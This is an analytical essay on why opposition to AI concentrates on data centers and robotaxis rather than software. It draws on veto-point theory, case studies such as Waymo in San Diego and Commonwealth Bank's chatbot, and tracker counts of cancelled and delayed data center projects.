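# Why public backlash targets physical AI more than AI software

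## The claim and how to test it

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly in the mid-2020s, and much of it concerns physical things in particular places. Residents fight data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Taxi drivers and city councils object to driverless cars. People also complain a good deal about AI software, but it reaches them through phones and computers they already have, and it seems to spread with fewer public fights.

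Several commentators have drawn a general rule from this. An article in Fast Company Middle East argues that invisible technology is much harder to protest against, so people protest against the buildings, the only tangible part of AI they can find. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* emphasizes power instead of visibility. Opponents may be unable to stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude models, but they can speak at a council meeting. Either explanation could be true without the other.

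### A robotaxi and a chatbot

Waymo, an affiliate of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver. People could see them on San Diego streets by January 2026, months before the service opened. Waymo needed approval from two state agencies to carry paying passengers there. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads, approved a larger territory for Waymo on November 21, 2025. The state's utilities commission, which licenses passenger services, then had to accept the company's updated passenger safety plan.

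Outsiders could object before that second decision. As the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains, any person may file a protest within 20 days. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, filed one, as did its taxicab advisory committee. Another 29 organizations and individuals wrote in support. The transit agency feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks, that taxis would lose business, and that local governments had no say. Commission staff set both protests aside. Under the commission's rules, a protest may point to an error in the filing or a breach of the law, but it may not rest on a policy objection to something the commission has already authorized. Waymo had argued that the commission considered and rejected a municipal veto when it created the program,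 to avoid a patchwork of local regulations. Staff approved the plan on August 14, 2026, and *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported a week later that the company was ready to start.

San Diego's politicians were nearly unanimous in wanting local oversight, but their votes made no difference because they only asked others to act. The transit board voted 12–1 in January to oppose expansion without local oversight, according to the Times of San Diego (2026). Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that in September every council member present backed a resolution asking the state to let cities decide. Portland, Oregon, may turn out differently because its draft rules would require a city permit, and Waymo told OPB (2026), the public broadcaster there, that it would not operate without one.

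The software case is Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which launched the customer service chatbot Hey CommBank in late 2024. By May 2026 the chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without a human employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. Each customer uses it alone, on a private screen. Far from those customers, hundreds of contractors who handled the bank's chats for Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg, reportedly lost their jobs as the AI took over more of the work. UC Today's *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (2026) reports both these cuts and the bank's statement that it added more than 140 contact-center roles in Australia over six months.

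Judging by public accounts, consent was an internal matter. The bank's managers made the decision, Microsoft helped build the platform, and there was no California-style public filing for anyone to protest. Staff and their union objected later, after the bank announced in July 2025 that AI would replace at least 45 Australian customer service workers. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that the bank reversed the decision in August under pressure from both. The bank called the announcement an error but did not give up the AI.

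Regulators have authority over such systems too, but they tend to intervene after launch. In September 2026 the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 announced that an AI voice agent would take some of its calls about broadband faults (EconoTimes, *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls*). A day later Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, updated its position. In *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026), it judges that its current rules give companies enough certainty to invest in AI for customers, and it promises to act quickly if evidence of harm emerges. Ofcom therefore relies on general rules and on what it learns once customers are using the system, whereas California's agencies decide before the first paid ride.

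These two cases don't fit the simple version of the rule very well. Waymo got its approval despite formal objections, and the bank's staff saved 45 jobs without a public hearing.

### Terms, and four claims in one

Physical AI is AI that depends on a visible object in a particular place, such as Waymo's cars. The term covers data centers, driverless vehicles and robots, though robot makers often exclude data centers. In a software deployment, such as the bank's chatbot, an organization uses AI through programs on existing computers and phones and places nothing new in public. A veto point is a step at which a person or body can stop a project by refusing consent. The DMV and the utilities commission were veto points for Waymo. The 20-day protest window was not, because staff could approve the plan despite objections.

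Compute is the computing power available for building and running AI models. Developers use it for training, which adjusts a model using large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model, for instance to answer a bank customer's question. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability within months or a few years. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen.

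With these terms the rule about physical AI comes apart into four claims:

1. Physical AI draws more protest than software does.
2. Protest against physical AI succeeds more often.
3. Software deployment has few veto points.
4. Popular resistance would therefore do little to slow AI's effects in a fast takeoff.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. Data centers might attract most of the protest only because developers proposed so many of them in a short time. People might protest often and lose, as the San Diego transit agency did. Software might have few formal veto points and still meet effective resistance from employees who refuse to work with it or customers who insist on a human.

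Much also depends on what counts as protest. Fortune (2026) lists objections to AI software, such as complaints about "slop" (cheap machine-made content that clutters the internet), AI-generated Super Bowl advertisements and Google's turn toward AI-directed search. Few of the people complaining had a meeting to attend or an application to oppose, so their anger leaves less of a record than a rezoning fight. Strikes are an intermediate case, because they need a workforce but no disputed building. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that Samsung's employees in South Korea threatened to strike and got a deal, although they wanted a larger share of the profits from AI chips and were not trying to stop anything.

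The "therefore" in the claim about a fast takeoff depends on some unstated premises. These are that most of the effects would arrive through software rather than vehicles and robots, that developers would already have the compute they needed, so refusing them new buildings would come too late, and that legislatures would not create new veto points in time. A delay would also matter more in a fast takeoff. Almost nine months passed between the DMV's approval of Waymo's larger territory and the commission's approval of its safety plan, and Waymo itself took two of those months to file. A wait that long is ordinarily a nuisance to one company, but it would cover most of a takeoff that lasted a year.

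### Uses of AI and inputs to AI

Vehicles and robots are uses of AI, while data centers are an input to all AI, including software. If California had refused Waymo, San Diego would have had no Waymo robotaxis, but little else about AI would have changed. If a county refuses a data center, the developer will later have less compute than it planned, unless it finds the capacity elsewhere. It then chooses which products get less compute, so the refusal doesn't shut down any particular chatbot. Stopping a data center therefore affects software indirectly, and the effect is spread thinly over every use of AI.

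This complicates the claim that software has few veto points. There may be few when a bank switches on a chatbot, but the chatbot runs in a data center that needed permits. How much local politics can affect software therefore depends on how much the supply of compute limits what software companies can do.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the connection is loose. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they grant that opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to register anger about AI, but they expect AI companies to overcome opposition to the projects that matter to them and accept losing a good share of the rest. They also think demand for central computing may fall, because Chinese laboratories are making strong models smaller and cheaper to run, enthusiasts run free models on their own computers,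 and Apple and Google support AI that works directly on a phone. That argument is stronger for inference than for training, since training a model small enough for a phone may still require a very large facility.

They also worry about distraction, writing that AI companies would rather fight over how fast they build than over how schools, hospitals and law firms should use their products. This claim is harder to assess because it assumes that people who crowd into a zoning hearing would otherwise have campaigned about AI in medicine. It is at least as likely that many of them would not have campaigned at all, or that a local fight first gets them interested.

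A canceled data center and a banned robotaxi service do not belong in the same tally of evidence. This is because a ban removes a use of AI from a city, while the effect of a cancellation depends on what the developer does next.

### The denominator problem

A count of protests means little without the number of deployments that companies attempted. If residents protest against 50 of 200 proposed data centers, and workers or customers protest against 50 of 20,000 new AI customer service systems, the counts are equal but the rates are 25% and 0.25%. With different numbers of attempted deployments, the same counts could produce the reverse ranking.

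Published figures often lack that second number. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. It does not give the total number of projects proposed or under way. The count also combines blocked projects, which officials refused or developers canceled, with delayed ones, which may still be built. Fortune (2026) reported in January that two-thirds of the projects one group was tracking had been affected. But if a group starts tracking projects only when opposition appears, that share will be high even if construction goes smoothly elsewhere.

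The first difficulty with software is deciding what unit to count. Commonwealth Bank's new platform, which manages more than two million customer conversations a month, could count as one deployment or as one for each branch of the business, and someone who cares about exposure might count every conversation. Surveys of companies help a little. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of 275 customer service leaders told the research company Gartner that their organizations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% of the workforce. That rate has a known base, but it measures job cuts, not backlash. Nobody seems to track protests against chatbots as persistently as Data Center Watch tracks those against data centers, so a lack of recorded protests may partly reflect a lack of people recording them.

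The right denominator also depends on the claim. Comparing how much protest each technology draws requires dividing protests by attempted deployments, while comparing how often protest works requires dividing successes by protests. Measuring the effect of protest on AI instead requires an estimate of what companies would have built if nobody had objected. Schneier and Sanders observe that opponents seem to win most often against early, speculative proposals that were unlikely to be completed anyway. Counting those wins may therefore overstate the effect of protest. Wins can also be reversed. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued, and the settlement let construction proceed.

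Projects that companies never attempt cause an error in the opposite direction. If Portland writes strict rules and Waymo stays away, researchers may find no application, protest or refusal, even though resistance has kept the cars out.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Counts of stopped projects show that resistance happens and sometimes succeeds. They are poor evidence of motive, because a resident worried about the water supply and one worried about her job can sign the same petition.

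Legislative records show where veto points exist and who holds them, but only if one checks what each bill would have done. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) names seven states where bills on autonomous vehicles failed, and credits union leaders with defeating legislation in many places. A failed bill keeps robotaxis out of a state that forbids them until the legislature acts, but if state law doesn't address them, the failure of a restrictive bill leaves them free to operate.

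Polls are better evidence of motive. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a survey in which only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home, so noise or a spoiled view from an existing building cannot explain most of the opposition. To test whether AI does, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a LessWrong post, suggests comparing data centers with projects unrelated to AI. Transmission lines, which the post considers almost harmless, poll about as badly as coal plants, so some of the hostility to data centers may be hostility to large construction of any kind. But the post also reports that data centers now poll well below coal plants, and that gap needs another explanation.

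Researchers have studied whom people blame when a machine takes someone's job. When they change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same, they can isolate a cause, which they can't do with polls or counts. But participants' answers about an imagined layoff may not reliably predict whether they would strike over a real one.

No data exist on popular resistance during a fast takeoff, so that part of the argument has to rely on slower episodes and on reasoning about compute and time. Axios contrasts two such episodes. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, lost, while protests against nuclear power helped slow its adoption. Both movements had physical targets at known locations.

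## Why things with a location are easier to oppose

A fixed location could help opponents in several ways. Political scientists identified most of these decades ago while studying regulation, health insurance and the US Congress, and a few writers have since applied them to AI. The explanations mostly lead to the same conclusions about data centers, but to much more varied ones about a robot in a warehouse that outsiders never enter.

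### Who bears the costs

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't help, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. The problem gets worse as the group grows. A few people who each stand to lose a lot may therefore organize better than millions who each stand to gain a little. For example, if a proposed data center would keep 200 households awake and run chatbots for people all over the world, a public hearing on it will probably draw the households but not the chatbot users.

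The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to classify policies. According to *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980), he asked whether a policy's costs fall on a few people or on many, and asked the same about its benefits. One of his examples of a concentrated cost is a highway program that destroys a particular community. When a few people bear the costs and a few others get the benefits, Wilson expected both sides to organize, keep bargaining, recruit allies and go to court. When a few people benefit at a small cost to everyone else, he expected the beneficiaries to get their way and avoid attention.

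A data center usually sets an organized developer against organized neighbors. A customer service chatbot is more likely to benefit a few people without attracting much notice. Even if it is worse than a human agent, the company saves a lot of money and each customer loses a few minutes.

Data centers also give their host towns unusually little in return. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why are communities pushing back against data centers* (2026), construction work lasts a year or two and sometimes goes to people from other states, and the finished facility needs very few employees. *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) contrasts this with older, dirtier industries, which had loyal local supporters because the town depended on the factory. A data center campus the size of a shopping mall might employ a few hundred technicians and security guards, so no local group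 defends it.

But Garimella also cites polls in which about 70% of people in both parties oppose data centers, whether or not they live near one. If local harms caused the opposition, people who live farther away should be less opposed. The polls don't necessarily contradict Olson's argument, which is about who takes action rather than who disapproves. Someone 500 miles away can tell a pollster that she dislikes data centers without attending a hearing.

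A deeper problem with Wilson's distinction is that politics partly decides where the costs fall. Microsoft, for example, has promised to pay electricity rates high enough to protect households near its data centers, and to forgo local tax breaks. Because of this problem, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, abandons the distinction and uses whether each side is organized instead. Gustavsson, criticizing Wilson, points out that the choice of baseline also affects whether a cost counts as concentrated. Ending a tax break for data centers imposes a concentrated cost compared with current law, but compared with a law with no tax breaks, it only removes a cost to other taxpayers.

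The chapter's example of a group that can't organize is the future victims of gun violence, who don't yet know who they are. People who will lose their jobs to software in a few years are in much the same position. But people who have already lost their jobs can organize, and the union at Commonwealth Bank of Australia helped save 45 jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than workers in earlier waves of automation. Software can therefore impose concentrated costs too, although its victims may find each other later than a building site's neighbors do.

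### Veto points and the status quo

Even a well-organized group may have no way to stop what it opposes. Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, compared how doctors in Sweden, France and Switzerland fought national health insurance and limits on their fees. Swedish doctors had the least political success, though they should have had the most if power came from the group itself. They were the scarcest, with one for every 1,120 inhabitants in 1959 against one for every 710 in Switzerland, and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association.

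Immergut argues that a law must pass through a series of decisions, and that a group's influence depends on its access to the people who can block the law along the way. Sweden's governments had secure majorities in parliament, so nobody could overturn ministers' decisions. French governments lacked stable majorities, which gave doctors a chance to sway members of parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum. She concluded that these veto points are features of political systems, not of the groups that use them.

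Residents who oppose a data center may need to persuade only a majority of the county board to refuse a zoning change. A bank's customers may be just as angry about its chatbot and far more numerous, but no such board votes on whether the bank can use it.

A location helps opponents only if the law requires officials to decide whether a project can be built there. In Loudoun County, Virginia, through which an estimated 70% or more of the world's internet traffic passes, developers until recently built most data centers "by right". The projects complied with existing zoning, so they needed no public hearing or board approval, as The Avery Review explains. Neighboring Prince William County, by contrast, prohibits data centers in agricultural districts, according to the AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*. Developers can ask a zoning board for a variance, an exception for applicants who can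 prove that the rule would cause them hardship.

Landowners can also refuse to sell. Darbro describes two farmers in northern Kentucky, Ida Huddleston and Delsia Bare, who turned down $26 million in early 2026 for land that a developer wanted for a 2,000-acre data center. Their refusal kept their farm out of the project, but they could not stop other owners from selling.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives a more formal version of the theory. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Each player accepts only changes that bring policy closer to the one it prefers, and only changes that every player accepts can pass. Adding a veto player can shrink this set of changes but never enlarge it, so change tends to get harder as the number of veto players rises. However, a new player whose views lie between those of the existing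 ones makes no difference.

Whether additional veto players help opponents of AI depends on the status quo. When a developer proposes a data center, the status quo is an empty field, and each additional veto player helps to keep it empty. When people object to software already in use, the status quo includes the software, and veto players make it harder to restrict. A federal ban on a type of chatbot would need approval from the House, the Senate and the president, or from two-thirds of both chambers. Vetoes can also protect data centers. Reader Supported News' *Opposition to Data Centers* reports that Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium on them, but the governor vetoed it.

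Delay also helps opponents of a physical project, because the developer can't build while officials consider a permit. People usually go on using software while officials consider a complaint about it. Regulators, labor protections and professional licensing adapt over years or decades, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release. Veilleux-Lepage (2026) calls this mismatch the "tempo problem" in *Beyond Misuse*, a study of AI and political violence.

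But counting veto points isn't enough to predict the outcome. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary and argues that an opposition's ability to use veto points depends on how stable the parties' relations are with each other and with voters. Governments can also remove veto points. Fortune describes state bills that would limit local control over zoning, including one that New Hampshire's legislature defeated in May 2026. It also describes a lawsuit in which developers asked a court to overturn a zoning decision in Chatham County, North Carolina.

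### Blame and substitute targets

People can punish an official for a harm only if they can connect the official to it. R. Douglas Arnold, a political scientist who studied the US Congress, called this traceability. In his account, a voter has to notice an effect, identify the government action that caused it, and see what a particular politician contributed to it. Residents can often do all three with a data center, because they can hear the cooling fans, look up the rezoning decision, and read in the minutes how each council member voted.

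When software causes serious harm, there is more often no person who clearly decided to cause it. Veilleux-Lepage calls this an accountability gap. For example, an algorithm might refuse a claim for benefits because of design choices made months earlier by people who knew nothing about the claimant.

Traceability doesn't require a location, though. Commonwealth Bank announced its job cuts and attributed them to AI, so its staff knew whom to blame. A visible object is also easy to blame for harm it didn't cause. Higher electricity bills are among the most common complaints about data centers, but Garimella cites research that found no good evidence that data centers had raised prices significantly, at least through 2024.

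Veilleux-Lepage thinks the accountability gap also changes whom people attack. If nobody seems responsible for a harm, people may direct their anger at the individuals, institutions and buildings that make the system visible. As technology executives hire more guards, the risk may also shift to researchers on open campuses, or to local politicians who approved a data center and whose home addresses are public.

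In April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center less than a week earlier, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The shooting fits the idea that local officials become targets. Four days later, a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That attack came after the shooting, and the suspect had written about human extinction, not data centers, so the two events do not show anger moving from executives to officials.

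Veilleux-Lepage presents the argument as a theoretical framework and does not test it on a representative set of cases. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties he describes, while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. In 2020, people attacked 5G phone masts because of a false theory that linked them to COVID-19. These attacks are better evidence that visibility matters, because the masts had not caused the harm but were something people could find.

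Some writers would reject extending this from violence to ordinary protest. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) also describes a tendency to interpret structural problems through their most visible symptoms, but it argues that state and media elites encourage this to redirect public frustration. It treats campaigns against data centers as a direct response to material insecurity. If that is right, the protesters have not substituted one target for another.

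### Widening the fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many bystanders join it, so the losing side has a reason to draw more people in. *Note on Masley’s “I think the data center backlash is mostly about data centers”* (Caulfield, 2026) applies this to AI and credits Dave Karpf with the term "conflict expansion". Opponents can present the same data center as a loss of farmland, as pollution in a poor neighborhood, or as the place where a factory or affordable housing should have gone. Caulfield calls data centers "an issue stem cell" because they can turn into so many other issues. Reporters can also easily write a local, state or national version of the story.

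The complaints that Spotlight PA (2026) collected fit this description. They include electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land use, tax breaks and distrust of the billionaires who own technology companies. Caulfield adds that most people heard dozens of negative stories about data centers before politicians had told them what to think. Coal plants and wind farms have loyal supporters in one party or the other, which limits how unpopular they can become, but data centers had no such supporters when they arrived.

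This is a weak explanation of why physical AI draws more backlash than software, because software is at least as adaptable. AI programs affect jobs, schools, copyright and children's safety, so many groups could make chatbots their own issue. Caulfield also suggests that reporters, academics and influencers pay a lot of attention to data centers because AI threatens their own work. That might explain why data centers get more coverage than coal plants, but if he is right, chatbots should get plenty of coverage too.

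A building site gives all these groups a demand they can share. A farmer, a climate activist and a taxpayer may have little in common, but they can all ask the county to vote no on the project. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes a movement without such a demand. The Occupy protesters who camped near Wall Street in 2011 had a visible location and a great deal of public attention, but there was no proposal for the site that they could ask officials to reject. They never agreed on a program and, according to the chapter, they accomplished nothing.

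### Who chose the software

Software may also meet less resistance because many of its users want it. People who dislike ChatGPT can avoid it, and a neighbor's use of it doesn't keep them awake. Veilleux-Lepage cites a Pew survey which found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by 2025, about twice the share in 2023. These users may eventually defend the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a hypothetical conflict in which people who depend on AI politically oppose those it has harmed.

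The weakness in this explanation is that people often don't choose the software they have to use. Employers decide which programs their staff work with, and companies decide whether a chatbot answers the phone. Futurism reports that a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI, but this kind of resistance happens outside permit hearings and leaves little public record.

People choose to ride in robotaxis, just as they choose to use AI software, yet taxi drivers and transit agencies object to robotaxis. Voluntary use alone therefore can't explain why physical AI draws more backlash than software. It matters more whether people who never chose the technology have to share a street, a power grid or a workplace with it.

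### Leverage

Garimella's main explanation is that the public now has leverage over large technology companies, after two decades without it. To build data centers, these companies need land, zoning changes and permits, and local residents have a say over all three. Social media companies changed how teenagers spent their time without needing permission from the towns where those teenagers lived.

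Opponents can have leverage without a veto, because a company that expects a refusal may make concessions before anyone votes. Sympathetic writers also think that having this leverage changes the protesters. The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For* argues that people rise to the occasion when they have something to do, and that individuals struggle to know what to do about surveillance or unaccountable technology owners. Common Dreams makes a similar case for permits and referendums, and argues that the buildings' visibility is a strategic advantage.

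Garimella thinks companies cannot simply buy consent. They need the public's consent to build the data centers that would produce the benefits they have promised, but the public wants to see those benefits first. When a company tries to get around this by offering a town a lot of money, residents suspect a catch.

None of this is specific to AI. Bryce (2026) notes in *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech* that residents have rejected applications from wind and solar developers in the same way. This supports the idea that needing land makes an industry vulnerable, whatever it builds. But a town's leverage depends on whether the developer can build elsewhere, and it has very little if ten other towns would do just as well.

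### The arithmetic of approvals

A simple probability calculation from Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984) shows how much those alternatives matter. They studied why a federal economic development program in Oakland, California, fell short of expectations, and were struck by how unlikely a program is to succeed when many separate bodies have to agree to it.

Suppose a data center needs approval from *n* bodies that decide independently, and each says yes with probability *p*. The project passes with probability *p*ⁿ. With four bodies and an 80% chance of approval from each, that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the project will probably fail even though each body will probably approve it.

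Now suppose the developer can apply at *k* interchangeable sites. An application fails at any one site with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵏ

With the same numbers, a developer that tries two sites has a 65% chance of getting its data center. The chance rises to 93% with five sites and 99.5% with ten. Opponents would win in most of the towns, but the developer would still almost certainly get to build in one of them.

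The main difference between data centers and robotaxis is that one data center site can replace another, provided it has enough power and suitable land, because users rarely care where a chatbot runs. Robotaxis in Phoenix cannot provide rides in Boston. If Boston requires the same four approvals, the chance of robotaxis there stays at 41% no matter how many other cities approve them.

Being able to switch sites helps a developer that needs one building more than it helps an industry that needs many. If companies need five of the ten sites, the chance of getting at least five is about 39%. Refusals also delay projects and add expense, even when another town eventually agrees.

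A statewide ban would block every site in the state at once, so the outcomes at different sites would no longer be independent. If all ten sites are in one state, and there is a 30% chance that the state bans data centers, the developer's chance of building on at least one site falls from 99.5% to about 70%. Adding sites in that state can't raise it above 70%. Splitting the ten sites between two states, each with an independent 30% risk of a ban, raises the chance to about 88%. Splitting them would not help against a national ban, which would cover both states.

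Protest can link the outcomes at different sites even without a ban. If residents copy a campaign that worked in the next county, one refusal makes another more likely. In the extreme case, where all ten sites pass or fail together, ten sites are no better than one, and the chance is 41% again. Conflict expansion could therefore matter more in the next town than in the town where it started.

Approvals at a single site may also depend on each other. If four boards always agree, they act as one board, and the project's chance of approval is 80% instead of 41%. This resembles Tsebelis's point that a like-minded veto player adds no further constraint. Developers may also be able to reapply. If the boards decide independently and each allows a second application with another independent 80% chance, the probability of getting all four approvals rises from 41% to 85%.

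*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model and concluded that its results depend on its assumptions. The results here also depend on assumptions. If each approval has a 50% chance, ten sites give only a 48% chance of getting one data center. The formula is useful for comparing situations, but it can't forecast how many projects will go ahead.

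### Machines nobody sees

Most of these mechanisms predict resistance to a large data center that needs a public vote, so that resistance doesn't show which of them caused it. A robot in a closed warehouse is a better test because it is a physical machine in a particular place, but only the people who work there see it.

| Mechanism | Where it predicts effective resistance | Prediction for the warehouse robot |
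|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | A few people lose a lot and can organize | Workers resist; neighbors mostly don't |
| Veto points | Someone can refuse consent | Little success, unless a contract gives workers a say |
| Traceability | People can link a harm to a decision | More resistance to announced layoffs than to a quiet end to hiring |
| Conflict expansion | Many groups can adopt the issue | Little, unless workers attract outside attention |
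| Permission before use | Delay keeps the technology out | Little, because complaints start after installation |
| Willing users | People who didn't choose it are exposed to it | Workers object; customers hardly notice |
| Leverage | Opponents control something the company needs | Workers have leverage until robots can do their jobs |
| Target substitution | The people responsible are hard to reach and something visible is not | Anger goes to more visible targets, such as the building |

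If warehouse robots spread with as little opposition as chatbots, then being physical contributes less to backlash than being in public and needing permission. If workers strongly resist the robots, then control over labor and harm concentrated on a small group explain more of the backlash, and software that replaces the same number of people should meet similar resistance.

By contrast, when a developer can build a data center by right, neighbors have nothing to vote on, even though they can see and hear it and may pay for it in their electricity bills. Explanations based on costs and visibility predict that these neighbors will be as angry as any others, while Immergut's theory predicts that they will usually lose.

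## Data centers: projects stopped and projects moved

Americans have fought over data centers in hundreds of places, and several organizations track the results. Their totals differ widely because they count different things.

### The counts

Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, publishes the most quoted figures. It found that local opposition affected at least 48 projects in 2025, of which 31 were cancelled and 17 delayed. Fortune (2026) puts their combined value at $156 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that opposition affected at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the largest total for any quarter on record. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the number fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

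Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news site Heatmap, counts cancellations separately. It attributes two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025 to local opposition, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts (4,700 megawatts) of electricity. In the first quarter of 2026, Heatmap counted a little over 20 cancellations, while Data Center Watch listed 75 affected projects.

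According to the most recent figures, from Relae, community pushback stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae estimates the lost investment at $64 billion.

| Tracker | Period | Canceled or blocked | Delayed | Announced size |
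|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | 31 | 17 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Jan–Mar 2026 | 75 in both categories together | | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Apr–Jun 2026 | 45 in both categories together | | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2025 | 25 | not included | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap | Jan–Mar 2026 | more than 20 | not included | |
| Relae | Jul–Sep 2026 | 16 | not included | $64 billion |

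Cancellations clearly rose between 2024 and early 2026. The trend after that is less clear, because Data Center Watch's total fell 40% from one quarter to the next and Relae's figures for the following quarter use a different definition.

### Why the totals differ

Delays account for much of the gap. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* uses "blocked" for the whole first-quarter sum, including delayed projects. Heatmap's lower count for the same quarter suggests that most of the 75 were delays. But subtracting one tracker's figure from the other's would be unwise, since even their counts of cancellations in 2025 differ.

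Projects also change category, as the one in Saline Township, Michigan, did when a settlement reversed its rejection.

The dollar totals depend heavily on a few very large announcements. Projects in Data Center Watch's second-quarter count averaged $1.5 billion, while those in Relae's third-quarter count averaged $4 billion. The investor Kevin O'Leary is backing a $100 billion project in Utah, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). Delaying that project alone would add more to a quarterly total than all 45 projects affected between April and June combined. The totals are planned spending, so they don't measure developers' losses. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, presumably an error for $271 billion.

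Some of the blocked projects were never likely to be built. Common Dreams cites Clara Summer, a public advocate who works on PJM, the electric grid serving 67 million people from Delaware to Illinois. She said a developer may apply for permits in four or five jurisdictions for a single data center. If four refuse and the fifth approves, a tracker could record four blocked projects even though the developer built the one data center it planned.

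It can also be hard to know whether protest stopped a project. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250-megawatt, six-building campus. Rogelberg reports that the company cited zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings about water, air quality and costs. A tracker may be correct to list this as a victory for protest, but the company might have withdrawn over the delay even without the protests.

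Other errors make the counts too low. Heatmap News described its early list of contested projects as preliminary and probably an undercount. Data Center Watch found that a rumor sometimes set off organized resistance before any developer had filed an application. If a developer gives up at that stage, there may be no record of the project to count.

The share of projects affected is even less certain than the number. Heatmap's figures for 2025 include about 770 planned data centers. At least 99 of them (13%) faced local opposition, and the year's 25 cancellations equal about 3% of the planned total. Data Center Watch's 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments it began tracking in the second quarter of 2026. Opposition had grown by then, but Data Center Watch may also be quicker to notice contested projects.

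*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) instead starts with canceled projects, classifies the opponents' arguments by theme, and examines individual cases such as Project Harper in Peculiar, Missouri. This works better for learning what happened in a particular town, but because the sample consists of cancellations, it can't show how often similar protests fail.

### Local bans

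Counts of local bans vary even more. Brown's *A Look at the Growing Movement to Stop Data Centers* reports more than 100 proposed moratoria (temporary legal halts to permits or construction), including state and national proposals. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* reports more than 100 moratoria that local communities had already enacted. The Information searched thousands of legal documents and local news reports and found more than 300 bans by late June 2026 and more than 500 by the start of August.

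The largest figure includes temporary and permanent bans, and counts only those in force. New bans account for part of the rise, since more than 150 towns and counties passed them in July alone, many in emergency meetings. Adding those 150 to the earlier 300 gives only 450, so The Information may also have found older bans that it missed in June. All three figures are minimums, though, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

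Five hundred bans don't mean 500 stopped projects. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists places that acted before anyone had proposed a data center there:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while it writes land-use rules.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

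The same dispute can appear in both a count of bans and a count of canceled projects. The Rockefeller Institute names Peculiar, Missouri, as one of the towns that enacted a moratorium or ban, and one of the canceled projects Gutierrez counts was also in Peculiar.

The length of a ban matters too, but a count of bans in August 2026 would have treated a six-month halt in Lysander, New York, the same as a permanent ban in Monterey Park, California. Lysander's town board approved its halt unanimously in May, with more than 350 residents at the meeting, while it faced a proposal for a 300-megawatt campus. The halt ended in November unless the board renewed it. Monterey Park's voters passed their ban on data centers in June, Spotlight PA reports.

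### States and Congress

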